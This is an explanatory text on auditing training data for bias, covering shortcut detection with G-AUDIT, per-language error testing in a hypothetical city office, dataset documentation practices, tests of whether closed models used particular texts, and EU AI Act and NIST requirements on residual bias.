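The office replaces its labels with the desk that finally answered each message, and for C it uses the two clerks' corrections.

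### Look for proxies and shortcuts

The auditor next looks for shortcuts, like the water in the ship photographs, and for proxies, which are features that stand in for a characteristic such as race. Both can be hard for people to see. Lab Manager reports that models can predict a patient's sex, age, and self-reported race from a chest X-ray without being trained to, and that radiologists cannot identify race this way. Deleting the race column therefore does not stop a model from using race.

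*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool for finding shortcuts before anyone trains a model for the actual task. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built the tool. In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported its publication in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*.

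The method relies on the fact that a model can exploit an attribute, such as camera type, only if the attribute helps predict the label (utility) and the model can recognise the attribute from its input (detectability).

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y given A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose half of the messages in a file belong to the housing desk and half to the tax desk, so the uncertainty about a message's desk is 1 bit. If an old computer system added a footer to 90% of the housing messages and 10% of the tax messages, knowing whether a message has the footer cuts the uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The footer's utility is therefore 0.53. G-AUDIT also adjusts this figure for chance agreement.

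To measure detectability, the program splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one to predict the attribute from the image or text, and tests it on the remaining part. It repeats this until every record has a prediction, then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and actual attributes. If a disease changes how an image looks, the model might predict the clinic from signs of the disease, so the program trains separate models on the images with each label. It skips this separation when the label depends on the data, as death depends on a patient's condition. In that case, comparing only patients with the same outcome can create links that do not exist among patients in general.

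Drenkow and colleagues tried the method on ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with labels simplified to malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

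The top three have nothing to do with cancer but can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. They were still detectable after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. According to ICT&health, one clinic in the data treated mainly high-risk patients and the other was a general practice with far fewer cancers, so a model could learn to predict cancer from the camera used.

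A utility of 0.05 is small. With evenly split labels, a yes-or-no attribute that matched the label 63% of the time would have about that utility. To estimate how much such a link could hurt performance, Drenkow and colleagues added to the images an artificial marker that a model could always detect, gave it the same utility, and trained a model on them. They then tested the model on images in which the marker always indicated the wrong label, and the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough upper limit, because a real attribute is harder to detect than the marker, and its link with the disease would more likely vanish than reverse in a new clinic.

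The method also worked on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than race or sex did on two of three tasks. Specialty can be a proxy for sex or race, since the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the children's patients were Black. In 34,386 records from intensive care, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading. Auditors can easily overlook missing values because they tend to look at what is in a record.

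G-AUDIT ranks only recorded attributes. According to ICT&health, one of the skin clinics often put a ruler in the picture, but the ISIC analysis had no column for rulers, so the tool could point to them only indirectly, through the year and image size. The researchers also left out images with missing attributes, which may come disproportionately from particular clinics. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not predict the diagnosis in this dataset. A dataset with very few dark-skinned patients could get the same zero, and a model trained on it could still perform poorly for them.

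An attribute can also rank high without being a fault. The word "rent" is detectable and predicts the housing desk, and the office wants its tool to use it. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which attributes are legitimate. Drenkow and colleagues present the rankings as hypotheses, which an auditor can test by changing only the attribute. The office finds that one desk's messages came from an old system that added a footer. It trains a trial version of the tool, deletes the footer from some test messages, and finds that the tool sends more of them to the wrong desk. It then removes the footer from the training file.

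### Train the tool and test each group

A model's behavior depends on more than the faults in its dataset. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* trained two common types of model, logistic regression and a more complex random forest, in a simulated audit with a built-in gender bias. One measure of the gap between the sexes was 0.256 for logistic regression and 0.055 for the random forest, and the smaller gap could easily have been due to chance. This is a single simulation, but it shows why developers have to test the model they will use.

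The test data should come from the real setting. After the training file has closed, the office collects every message that arrives over a two-week period. Clerks who read the language decide which desk should receive each message, without seeing the tool's answer.

| Language | Test messages | Wrong desk | Error rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 30 | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| B | 300 | 18 | 6% | 3% to 9% |
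| C | 100 | 15 | 15% | 8% to 22% |

Overall, the tool sends 6.3% of messages to the wrong desk, which is below the 10% limit. The figure would have been 5.2% if the office had tested it on messages with the same mix of languages as the old file. The problem with C isn't visible in either figure.

The likely range is the usual 95% confidence interval. For an error rate p measured on n messages, it extends in each direction by approximately:

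margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.15 and n = 100, the margin is 7 percentage points. Solving for n gives the number of messages needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/margin²

For a margin of 2 points, the office would need about 1,225 messages in C. It gets 50 a week, so collecting them would take nearly half a year.

When a group is small, it is a mistake either to read 15% as an exact figure or to dismiss it because of the sample size. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 desks and three languages there are 60 combinations, and about three would look unusual by chance even if the tool treated them all the same. The office should name the groups it cares about before the test and confirm any surprising result on new messages.

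The test also has to cover the whole system. *From benchmark to user* recommends running known inputs through the complete product, including any step that routes inputs, and reporting results for each class at the settings the product uses. For the office, the complete product includes the web form and any software that detects a message's language.

### Decide whether to use, repair, restrict or reject

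To decide, the office compares each range with the 10% limit set at the start. The ranges for A and B lie entirely below the limit, so the tool meets the claim for those languages. The range for C runs from 8% to 22%, so the office has no good evidence for the claim that the tool works for C, though the test doesn't show that it fails either.

The office decides to use the tool for A and B and to keep sorting C by hand. If a clerk needs two minutes per message, sorting all 500 takes nearly 17 hours a week. The restricted tool saves 15 of those hours, and including C would save less than two more. That is too little to justify the risk of one in five C messages being sorted wrongly. The web form asks people which language they are using, so the restriction doesn't depend on software that might mistake one language for another.

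The restriction is fair to speakers of C only if the clerks can read their messages and have time to sort them promptly. If nobody in the office could read C, even a tool with a 22% error rate would improve on the old practice, which sent 36 of 100 messages to the wrong desk. The office might then use the tool for C as a stopgap, tell people its error rate, and make it easy to have a message redirected.

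Meanwhile, the office repairs the data. The clerks' decisions add about 50 labelled C messages a week, and the office can pay speakers of C to write more for the desks that have none. Messages written to order are acceptable for training, but the next test should again use real ones. If the improved tool gets 8% of C messages wrong, the office will need about 710 test messages to bring the top of the range down to 10%. It would need fewer if the error rate were lower.

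Rejection would be right if the tool failed for most users, or if the labels were so poor that no available data recorded the right desk. It would also be right if the errors were too harmful to tolerate even at the lowest error rate the tool could reach. If the tool had decided which families to evict, for example, the office should have stopped at the first step.

### Set triggers for a new audit

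Owotogbe and colleagues note that an audit's evidence can go out of date when the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use change. The office therefore decides in advance what will prompt a new audit, including a new version of the model, a new or merged desk, a change to the web form, C's share of users rising above 15%, and the passing of a year.

It also has clerks check a random sample from each language every month. A trigger based on complaints alone would be weaker, because people whose messages don't reach the right place may not know why nobody answered.

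Automatic monitoring of incoming data can help, but it can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes between detectable and harmful changes for chest X-rays. If the web form starts adding a greeting to every message, monitoring software will register a sudden change, though the tool may sort as well as before. If the city moves parking permits from the transport desk to the tax desk, messages about them will look the same, but the tool will send them all to the wrong desk, an error that only checking its answers would reveal.

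### When nobody recorded who belongs to a group

The office knows each message's language but not whether the writer is a native speaker. Suppose that 10% of the messages in A come from people still learning it. The tool's overall error rate for A is 5%, which puts only a loose limit on the rate for learners:

highest possible error rate for a group = overall error rate/group's share

Here that is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. The overall rate would have to be 1% or lower to guarantee on its own that learners stay within the 10% limit.

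One solution is to guess who belongs to the group, but guessing can hide part of a gap. Suppose the tool gets 15% of learners' messages wrong and 5% of everyone else's. The office guesses who is a learner from spelling mistakes. This flags 80% of learners but also 20% of other writers. Other writers far outnumber learners, so most of the people flagged are not learners. The measured error rates would be about 8% for those flagged and 5% for the rest, so the 10-point gap would look like about 3 points. This assumes that the guesses are unrelated to the tool's mistakes. If bad spelling causes the tool to make mistakes, the measured gap could be too large.

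Asking people is better. The office needs the information only for the test messages, so it can add a voluntary question to the form for a few weeks and store the answers separately, though people who decline may differ from those who answer. The office can also invite learners from a language school to write realistic messages. It would then know that the writers are learners, but the messages would be less natural. G-AUDIT would not help unless the office first recorded which writers are learners. If none of this is possible, the office should state that it has not tested the tool for learners, and it should not use the tool where an error could seriously harm them.

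### When the uses are unknown

The developer of a pretraining corpus cannot take the first step, because the corpus has no single intended use. The developer can still check properties that matter for almost any use, such as whether the text is in the labelled language and whether people wrote it. The organisation that later picks a use has to audit the model for that use. If the office buys a general-purpose model instead of training its own, it probably cannot inspect the corpus, and the 100 messages in C are no longer the model's only source of that language. The coverage ratio then matters less, and the test on real messages matters more.

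In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tested a way to do the developer's share with few resources. They audited the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, which has 26.5 million documents. The corpus's makers had used one procedure for more than a thousand languages. They could not test each language separately and asked users to review the filtering for the languages they care about.

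The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It could count and search the whole corpus but read no more than 300 documents per run. It was told to look for systematic defects but not given any examples. For each defect it suspected, it had to write a rule that selects the affected documents, such as all pages on certain web hosts. A native Slovak speaker then judged samples of the selected documents, mixed with random ones, without knowing which were which. A document counted as defective if it was junk or was not properly in Slovak.

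Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and produced seven different rules:

| What the rule selects | Share of corpus | Documents judged | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated pages on free hosting sites | 5.32% | 19 | 74% |
| Adult spam (three overlapping rules) | 0.20% to 0.39% each | 12 to 20 each | 83% to 100% |
| Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 81% |
| Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% |
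| Suspected machine translations | 0.28% | 14 | 7% |
| Random documents, for comparison | | 25 | 8% |

The most important discovery was 1.4 million machine-generated pages, which contain 12.3% of the words in the corpus and made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one 2023 crawl. About 87% of these pages would have passed even stricter thresholds on the language and duplication signals the researchers checked. The suspected machine translations turned out to be no worse than random documents. The rule for finding mislabelled Czech is right only about half the time, so deleting everything it selects would also remove genuine Slovak.

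The agent was no better at finding defects than a much simpler method. Šuppa and colleagues gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a fixed criterion and did not let it search. When those were the documents whose language the software was least sure of, the model produced four rules that the native speaker's labels supported, for $1.03. No single agent run produced more than three such rules. The simpler methods also found an advertising widget and a small network of adult pages that the agent had missed. The agent did add an exact count of the affected documents and an explanation of why the filters had let them through.

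The lasting benefit is the rules, which a developer can run again on the next version of the corpus, although some will stop working as spammers move to other hosts. All seven can check the whole corpus in less than a second because they use information that others had already computed for each document, such as its web address and language score. Having a language model classify every document would cost at least $12,000 each time.

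The audit leaves large gaps. One person judged only 255 documents, and nobody knows how many defects the methods missed. The researchers did not train a model to test whether removing the junk would improve the model. They also did not examine whether the good text represents Slovak speakers of different ages, regions or incomes, so someone building a medical assistant for older Slovaks would still have to check whether the data represents them. The researchers could not have found several of the defects without the detailed information that FineWeb-2's makers published about each document.

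## What documentation tells a developer who did not build the dataset

The city office could trace its messages because its own clerks had filed them. Most developers start from a dataset or model that someone else made. They cannot ask a colleague why all the messages in C date from one year, so they rely on whatever the maker wrote down.

### What the standard formats ask

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's makers answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, how others might use it, and who will distribute and maintain it. Three of the questions, in shortened form, bear directly on intended use:

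- Is the dataset a representative sample of some larger set, and how did you check?
- Could anything about its composition or collection lead to unfair treatment of some groups?
- Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?

If the office shares its 10,000 messages with another city, it could warn in the datasheet that the file leaves out people who went to the counter, that clerks sent 36 of the 100 messages in C to the wrong desk, and that nobody should train a tool for C on this file alone. A developer who had only the messages would probably miss all three points.

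Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them across the stages of work on a dataset. Gebru and colleagues also oppose generating datasheets automatically, because writing one by hand should make a dataset's creators think while they can still change how they collect the data.

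Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, focus on details about the people behind the text, such as the native language of those who labelled it. Google's data cards are a shorter version of the datasheet. Hugging Face gives uploaders a template for a "dataset card" with five sections, one of which covers social impact, biases and other limitations.

The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group of health and AI specialists published in 2024, adapt the idea to health data. They ask a dataset's makers to report which groups it includes and leaves out, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and which biases they know of. Unlike datasheets, they also ask developers who use the dataset to identify in advance the groups that a medical tool might harm, and to report how well the tool works for those groups.

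*TEDI* (2025) points out that no global standard specifies what dataset documentation must contain. One may be coming, since *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) describes a September 2025 draft with templates for datasets and models.

Even careful documentation can mislead if it describes a collection only as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, a collection covering four countries and four languages, and called its documentation "otherwise exemplary". But the agreement score for the Kenyan labels was only 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two annotators would agree on half the items by chance, a score of 0.13 means they agreed on about 57%. A developer building a tool for Kenya would need that figure, which a single description of all four countries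 doesn't provide.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A dataset's creators cannot foresee every use, they often don't know the demographics of the people in it, and a datasheet does not prove that the data are as described.

### How developers treat data work

Writing good documentation takes time that few employers reward. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies. Organisations typically prioritised documentation only when a regulation required it or a client asked for it, and practitioners thought it counted less towards promotion than product work. Under time pressure, some copied text from another system's documentation or left questions blank. Those who put off writing it often forgot details and had to reconstruct them.

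The people who write documentation are often not the ones who need it, which further weakens the incentive to write it. A reader at the same company may be able to phone the writers and ask for missing information, but a team that uses another organisation's model usually can't.

*CroissantMiner* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Sambasivan and colleagues in which 92% of the AI practitioners interviewed had experienced "data cascades", problems that begin with poor data practices and grow as a project continues. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study as finding that data work often gets less priority than building models. It also cites interviews in which practitioners were unsure why they should document data, how to do it, and what to include.

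Developers also find the documentation of public datasets inadequate. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a study of 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, which found that it was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data". Research papers have similar gaps. Paullada and colleagues cite a study of face datasets which found that many lacked an explanation of how annotators had assigned gender and race. Without that explanation, a developer comparing errors between groups cannot tell how the groups were defined.

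### How much of a dataset's page gets filled in

The largest count of dataset pages is in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), which examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) sampled 321 cards and coded the content of each part. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) checked 172 open datasets about students and learning.

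| What the researchers looked for | Where | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|
| A card with any text | 24,065 Hugging Face datasets | 30.9% |
| Something in all five sections | Cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets | 86.0% |
| Something in all five sections | Cards of datasets with no downloads | 7.9% |
| Who produced the source data | 321 Hugging Face cards | 18% |
| A data dictionary or similar documentation | 172 learning datasets | 64% |

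The picture is better for the datasets people actually use, because those with a card accounted for 95% of downloads. But "complete" is a low bar, since a card passed if there was any text under each of the five headings. In the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. In a card of 1,000 words, that would be about 21 words. (*CroissantMiner* cites the same study as showing that people complete such sections less than 2% of the time, but Yang and colleagues measured a share of the text, not a completion rate.)

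The missing 82% in the smaller sample matters a great deal for selection bias, because a developer who doesn't know who wrote the text in a dataset can't compare those people with the target population. Cards more often describe the dataset's language and size, which are much easier to find out from the data itself.

These counts are from 2023, and Hugging Face is much larger now, but recent evidence on models suggests that the gap persists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied automatically generated component lists for Hugging Face models and found that training datasets and limitations were among the major gaps. Models that named their datasets also tended to have better information on limitations.

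A developer who has the data but no documentation can write some of it. Díaz and colleagues suggest starting with who appears in the data and what the content is about, then checking how the two are associated. For a large text corpus, this might mean counting the words that refer to different groups, then the topics that appear with them. The counts depend on word lists and classifiers that have their own biases, as the audit of African American Language showed. The developer also can't use them to recover the makers' reasons for their choices or the documents a filter has already removed.

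### Whether documentation changes decisions

There is little evidence that documentation leads to less biased systems. Winecoff and Bogen found plausible reasons why it should help but only limited evidence linking it directly to better outcomes. Two experiments have tested some of the steps between reading a document and making a decision.

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a fictional assignment from a jewellery chain that wanted software to recognise thieves and detect suspicious behaviour. The engineers had about 25 minutes to decide whether and how to use a set of photographs for the software. Boyd had deliberately chosen an unbalanced set, in which about 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet, which stated that the source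 of the photographs was heavily male and white. Boyd asked all 23 engineers to think aloud as they worked.

Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. The result is only suggestive, because the groups were small and a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time if the datasheet had made no difference. The recordings make an effect more believable, because four of the seven first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. One noticed that the photographs came from a single website and concluded that they would share the demographics of its users.

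Asking people directly worked at least as well. By the end of an interview that included a question about ethical or legal issues, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had mentioned such an issue, as had 10 of the 11 with a datasheet. The remaining engineer had not read the datasheet. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by requiring someone to ask about bias before a project starts. But Winecoff and Bogen report that both groups struggled to turn their concerns into concrete plans.

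In the other experiment, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) added detailed cards to 42 popular Hugging Face models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. This suggests that documentation can affect which models people choose. It doesn't show that they chose more suitable ones, since a detailed card may attract people simply because it makes a model easier to use.

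Neither experiment had developers choose between a suitable and an unsuitable dataset, or measured the bias of a model they built. A better test would give teams the same task and several datasets, provide datasheets to half the teams, and compare the finished models' errors for each group.

### What California and the EU make companies publish

Companies tend to document their data when a law requires it, so legislators have begun to demand summaries of training data. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Will Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), it requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data across twelve categories. These include the types of data, how the company acquired and cleaned or filtered them, whether they contain private or copyrighted material, and whether any are synthetic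 (made by a machine).

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training data. The European Commission's template calls for the names of the large public datasets a company used and a list of the web domains it collected the most content from. Díaz and colleagues note that the Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they look for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. This information would be more useful to someone judging a model's suitability, but it is part of the technical documentation for regulators and does not have to appear in the public summary.

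Early disclosures under these laws have been vague. According to Orr, OpenAI's statement for California lists publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from other companies, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. It would not help the city office much either, because a list of source types does not show how much of the text is in C or who wrote it.

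Companies have reason to disclose little, because a detailed list of sources could expose them to copyright lawsuits and help competitors. The AI company xAI challenged the California law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Gebru and colleagues had already warned that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information.

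### What a summary of contents leaves out

Orr doubts that longer summaries of the same kind would make companies accountable. He argues that knowing what is in a dataset doesn't explain why it is there or how anyone could contest it. People build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and documentation written afterwards makes these decisions seem orderly and inevitable. One of his examples is that outsiders don't know how the crawlers used by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover and prioritize pages.

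A developer could truthfully describe both FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu as "filtered public web pages", but that description would leave out how much smaller the share of African American Language is in FineWeb-Edu. Few summaries would mention Common Crawl's ranking of websites, or how many of ImageNet's annotators had to agree before a label was accepted.

But Orr's contrast between contents and reasons is too sharp for judging fitness for use. The office needs to know how many messages or web pages in C a model learned from, and it can't learn that from a company's reasons for choosing a filter. Detailed facts can be useful without the reasons behind them, as the published details of each FineWeb-2 document were in the Slovak audit. Reasons matter more to someone who wants to challenge a choice, such as a group whose writing a filter removes.

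If a company discloses, even in a vague summary, that it used synthetic data or customers' conversations, a buyer can ask about that before signing a contract. The disclosure also puts the company on record, so a false one could have consequences. Gebru and colleagues argue that documentation helps people choose suitable datasets and lets careful creators stand out, and that these benefits outweigh the effort of writing it. This is plausible for a full datasheet, but the early summaries contain too little for anyone to compare two models on bias.

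### Testing a closed model from outside

When a company will not reveal its training data, outsiders can sometimes test whether it used particular texts. The tests rely on the fact that a model usually predicts text it has trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, present a test of this kind:

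1. Divide a document into passages and ask the model how probable it finds each token.
2. Combine several measures of how well the model predicts each passage into one score. The weights come from a small set of documents whose status the auditor already knows.
3. Combine the passage scores so that a few strongly recognised passages can outweigh many ordinary ones.
4. Compare the document's score with those of similar documents known to be absent from the training data.

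The comparison gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of absent documents that score at least as high)/(number of absent documents + 1)

If 2 of 99 absent documents score at least as high as the suspected one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. An auditor who classifies a document as used when its p-value is 0.01 or less will misclassify about 1% of unused documents, provided the absent documents are comparable.

Niu and colleagues tried the test on models whose training data they knew. The table shows the share of used documents that it detected while wrongly flagging 1% or 5% of the unused ones:

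| Documents | Stage of training | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic educational text | Post-training | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers | Post-training | 53.5% | 82.1% |

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 papers and a company used half of them in pretraining. At the 1% setting, the test would flag about 78 of the 500 used papers and 5 of the 500 unused ones. It would miss the other 422 used papers, so a negative result for one paper means very little. The medical records were easier to detect, probably in part because post-training repeats a small dataset, while a pretraining corpus is so large that each document has little effect.

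Testing a whole collection works much better than testing individual papers, because many weak signals add up. When half of the papers in a collection had been in the training data, the test detected this about 75% of the time for collections of 30 papers and essentially always for collections of 100. When false positives were limited to a tenth of the papers it flagged, the test could identify fewer than 10% of the individual papers that had been used.

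To run the test, the auditor needs the model's probability for every token, which an ordinary chat window does not provide, and enough comparable documents that the company did not use. The company cannot have used text written after the model's release, but such text may differ in topic or style from the documents in question, and that difference could produce false evidence of use. When Niu and colleagues put too many long answers in the comparison set for the medical records, false accusations exceeded the intended limit in one condition they tried.

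*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to detect whether a whole dataset was used to train a model. The method measures how strongly the model links each of thousands of keywords with each label, such as "happy" or "angry". It then checks how closely this pattern of links matches that of a reference model trained only on the suspected dataset. Many of the links are shortcuts peculiar to one dataset, so the pattern can be used to identify it.

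On four collections of text labelled by emotion, the method reached a nearly perfect AUC of 0.98. It did slightly worse than the best existing method at identifying collections of English by non-native writers, which shared fewer keywords. All the models had only 14 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to large ones. The method can also confuse a dataset with a near-duplicate. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, which rules out most closed commercial systems.

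Both tests are better suited to copyright and privacy disputes than to judging whether a model fits a purpose. If the office learns that its general-purpose model was trained on a newspaper written in C, it still doesn't know how much other text in C the training data included, whether that text resembles messages about parking permits, or whether post-training changed how the model handles the language. The 100 test messages in C are a small sample, but they show more directly whether the model suits the office's purpose.

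But the tests can help show whether an evaluation is trustworthy. A hospital that evaluates a model on a public set of medical questions has reason to check whether the model was trained on those questions, because overlap would inflate the model's score, as it could with the "Frankenstein" datasets.

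## What law and standards require when bias remains

Some bias usually remains after a developer has audited a dataset and fixed what it could, and the developer must then decide whether the system is good enough to use. Official guidance and the law cover how to find and reduce bias at length, but contain much less about how much bias is acceptable.

### NIST's guidance and the ACLU's objection

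*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) sets out NIST's position that the risk of bias cannot be reduced to zero, so organisations should measure bias, reduce it and manage what is left. The guidance is voluntary. It advises developers to ask whether a suitable dataset exists, because many start from whatever data they can get and adapt the question to fit. Before release, developers should check that the system stays within limits they set in advance. After release, they should monitor it, give people a way to challenge its decisions, and retrain or withdraw it if necessary.

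Schwartz and colleagues also argue that reducing risk often works better than trying to avoid it. An organisation that accepts that some failures will happen can spend its limited money on the biases most likely to hurt people.

The ACLU (2021), a US civil liberties organisation, had objected to this approach when NIST published a draft. The draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Down and colleagues, 2021), divided the work into planning, development and deployment. The ACLU pointed out that a system following these stages always ends up in use. It argued that many sources of bias may be impossible to remedy in practice. US postal codes, for instance, are often proxies for race because of a long history of segregated housing.

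The ACLU asked NIST to explain where developers should stop and how to judge whether a bias is intolerable. It added that tolerating bias is "almost always a normative decision", one that depends on values as well as measurements. An audit can show that a tool wrongly flags 20% of one group and 5% of another, but it can't determine whether those error rates are tolerable.

The final version met some of these requests:

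| What the ACLU asked for | Draft (2021) | Final version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| A diagram that shows where to stop | Three stages, no exit | Four stages, no exit |
| A role for the people a system affects | Names users and experts | Recommends consulting affected communities before deciding to build |
| Guidance on withdrawing biased systems | Developers can take them out of production | Withdrawal "may be necessary" after release |
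| A method for deciding when bias is intolerable | None | None |

Both versions advise rejecting some systems, such as those that are based on pseudoscience or exploit their users. Schwartz and colleagues describe one system that was supposed to infer job applicants' personalities from video, but it gave higher scores to people who wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. Rebalancing the training data would not make its scores a sound basis for hiring.

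A harder case is a competently built system whose remaining bias may still do too much harm. For such a system, the final version refers to "acceptable levels of bias" but gives no way to set them, so the ACLU's main complaint still applies.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest data rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 10 sets quality requirements for the data developers use to train, tune and test these systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment left these requirements unchanged.

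The table applies them to the firm that wants to rank applicants using 1,000 old applications, 800 from men and 200 from women, each with a manager's rating:

| Requirement | What an auditor checks | Example from the firm's file |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions about what the data measure | Whether the label records the thing of interest | The ratings record who impressed a manager, not who did the job well |
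| Relevant | Whether the records bear on the decision | Applications for jobs that no longer exist may not |
| Sufficiently representative | Each group's share and number of records, and the model's errors for that group | 200 women may be too few |
| Free of errors | A fresh check of labels in each group | Staff re-rate a sample without seeing names or old ratings |
| Complete | Missing values and missing kinds of people | The file may lack career breaks, or anyone over 50 |
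| Suited to the setting | Differences in place, behaviour or function | Applications in one country may not suit an office in another |
| Examined for bias | Risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and unlawful discrimination | If the model ranks women low, the firm hires few, and its next file has few successful women |
| Gaps identified | Which gaps prevent compliance and how to close them | The firm needs better labels, more applications from women, or a narrower use |

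An auditor has to judge all of this against the intended purpose, which the Act defines partly by the developer's instructions and advertising. A company therefore cannot declare a narrow purpose in its technical documents, audit the data for that purpose, and then market the product for broader uses.

As the sentence is worded, "to the best extent possible" applies only to errors and completeness, not to relevance or representativeness. A developer therefore could not defend the managers' ratings by showing that nothing better was available. "Possible" could also mean either technically possible or affordable. If the firm could pay experts to re-rate all 1,000 applications but checks only 200, an auditor would want to know why it did not check the rest.

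"Sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold either. The data need not mirror the population, and a developer can meet the requirement by combining several datasets. The most sensible test is whether the model works well enough for each group it will be used on.

Standards could make these terms more precise. Two European standards are in draft, prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on dataset quality. Once the EU officially recognises such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. Until then, each developer has to justify its own reading of "sufficiently".

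### What the Act requires for the bias that remains

Under Article 9 of the Act, developers of high-risk systems must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. Someone must then judge the remaining risk "acceptable". The Act sets no level of acceptable risk, but it requires developers to test against measures and thresholds they chose beforehand, as the city office did when it set its 10% limit before testing.

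The Act requires a company to fix the bias it can, even if it discloses that bias. Article 13 requires instructions that state a system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could create risks. They must also cover its performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". That qualifier could let a developer leave out the figures a buyer most needs, for instance that a screening tool makes three times as many errors on applicants with foreign degrees.

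One clause in Article 9 limits the whole procedure to risks that better design or better information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, this would leave out a bias that neither could reduce, which is the kind the ACLU worries about most. But Article 10 would still apply, so if a dataset cannot become sufficiently representative for a purpose, the developer cannot lawfully sell the system for that purpose and has to narrow the purpose or give up.

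The Act also bans some uses however good the data is. Article 5 prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons, and sorting individuals by their faces or other biometric data to deduce their race or sexual orientation. It also prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. Lawmakers have made the normative decision themselves for these uses, but the list is short.

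### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To test whether a model treats an ethnic group unfairly, a developer needs to know who belongs to that group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The original Article 10 made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The stated reason is that bias can arise in these cases too, for example in tools that score applications for public permits.

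A developer may use sensitive data only when doing so is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping this condition, according to the National Law Review. The developer must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, record its reasons for using it, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

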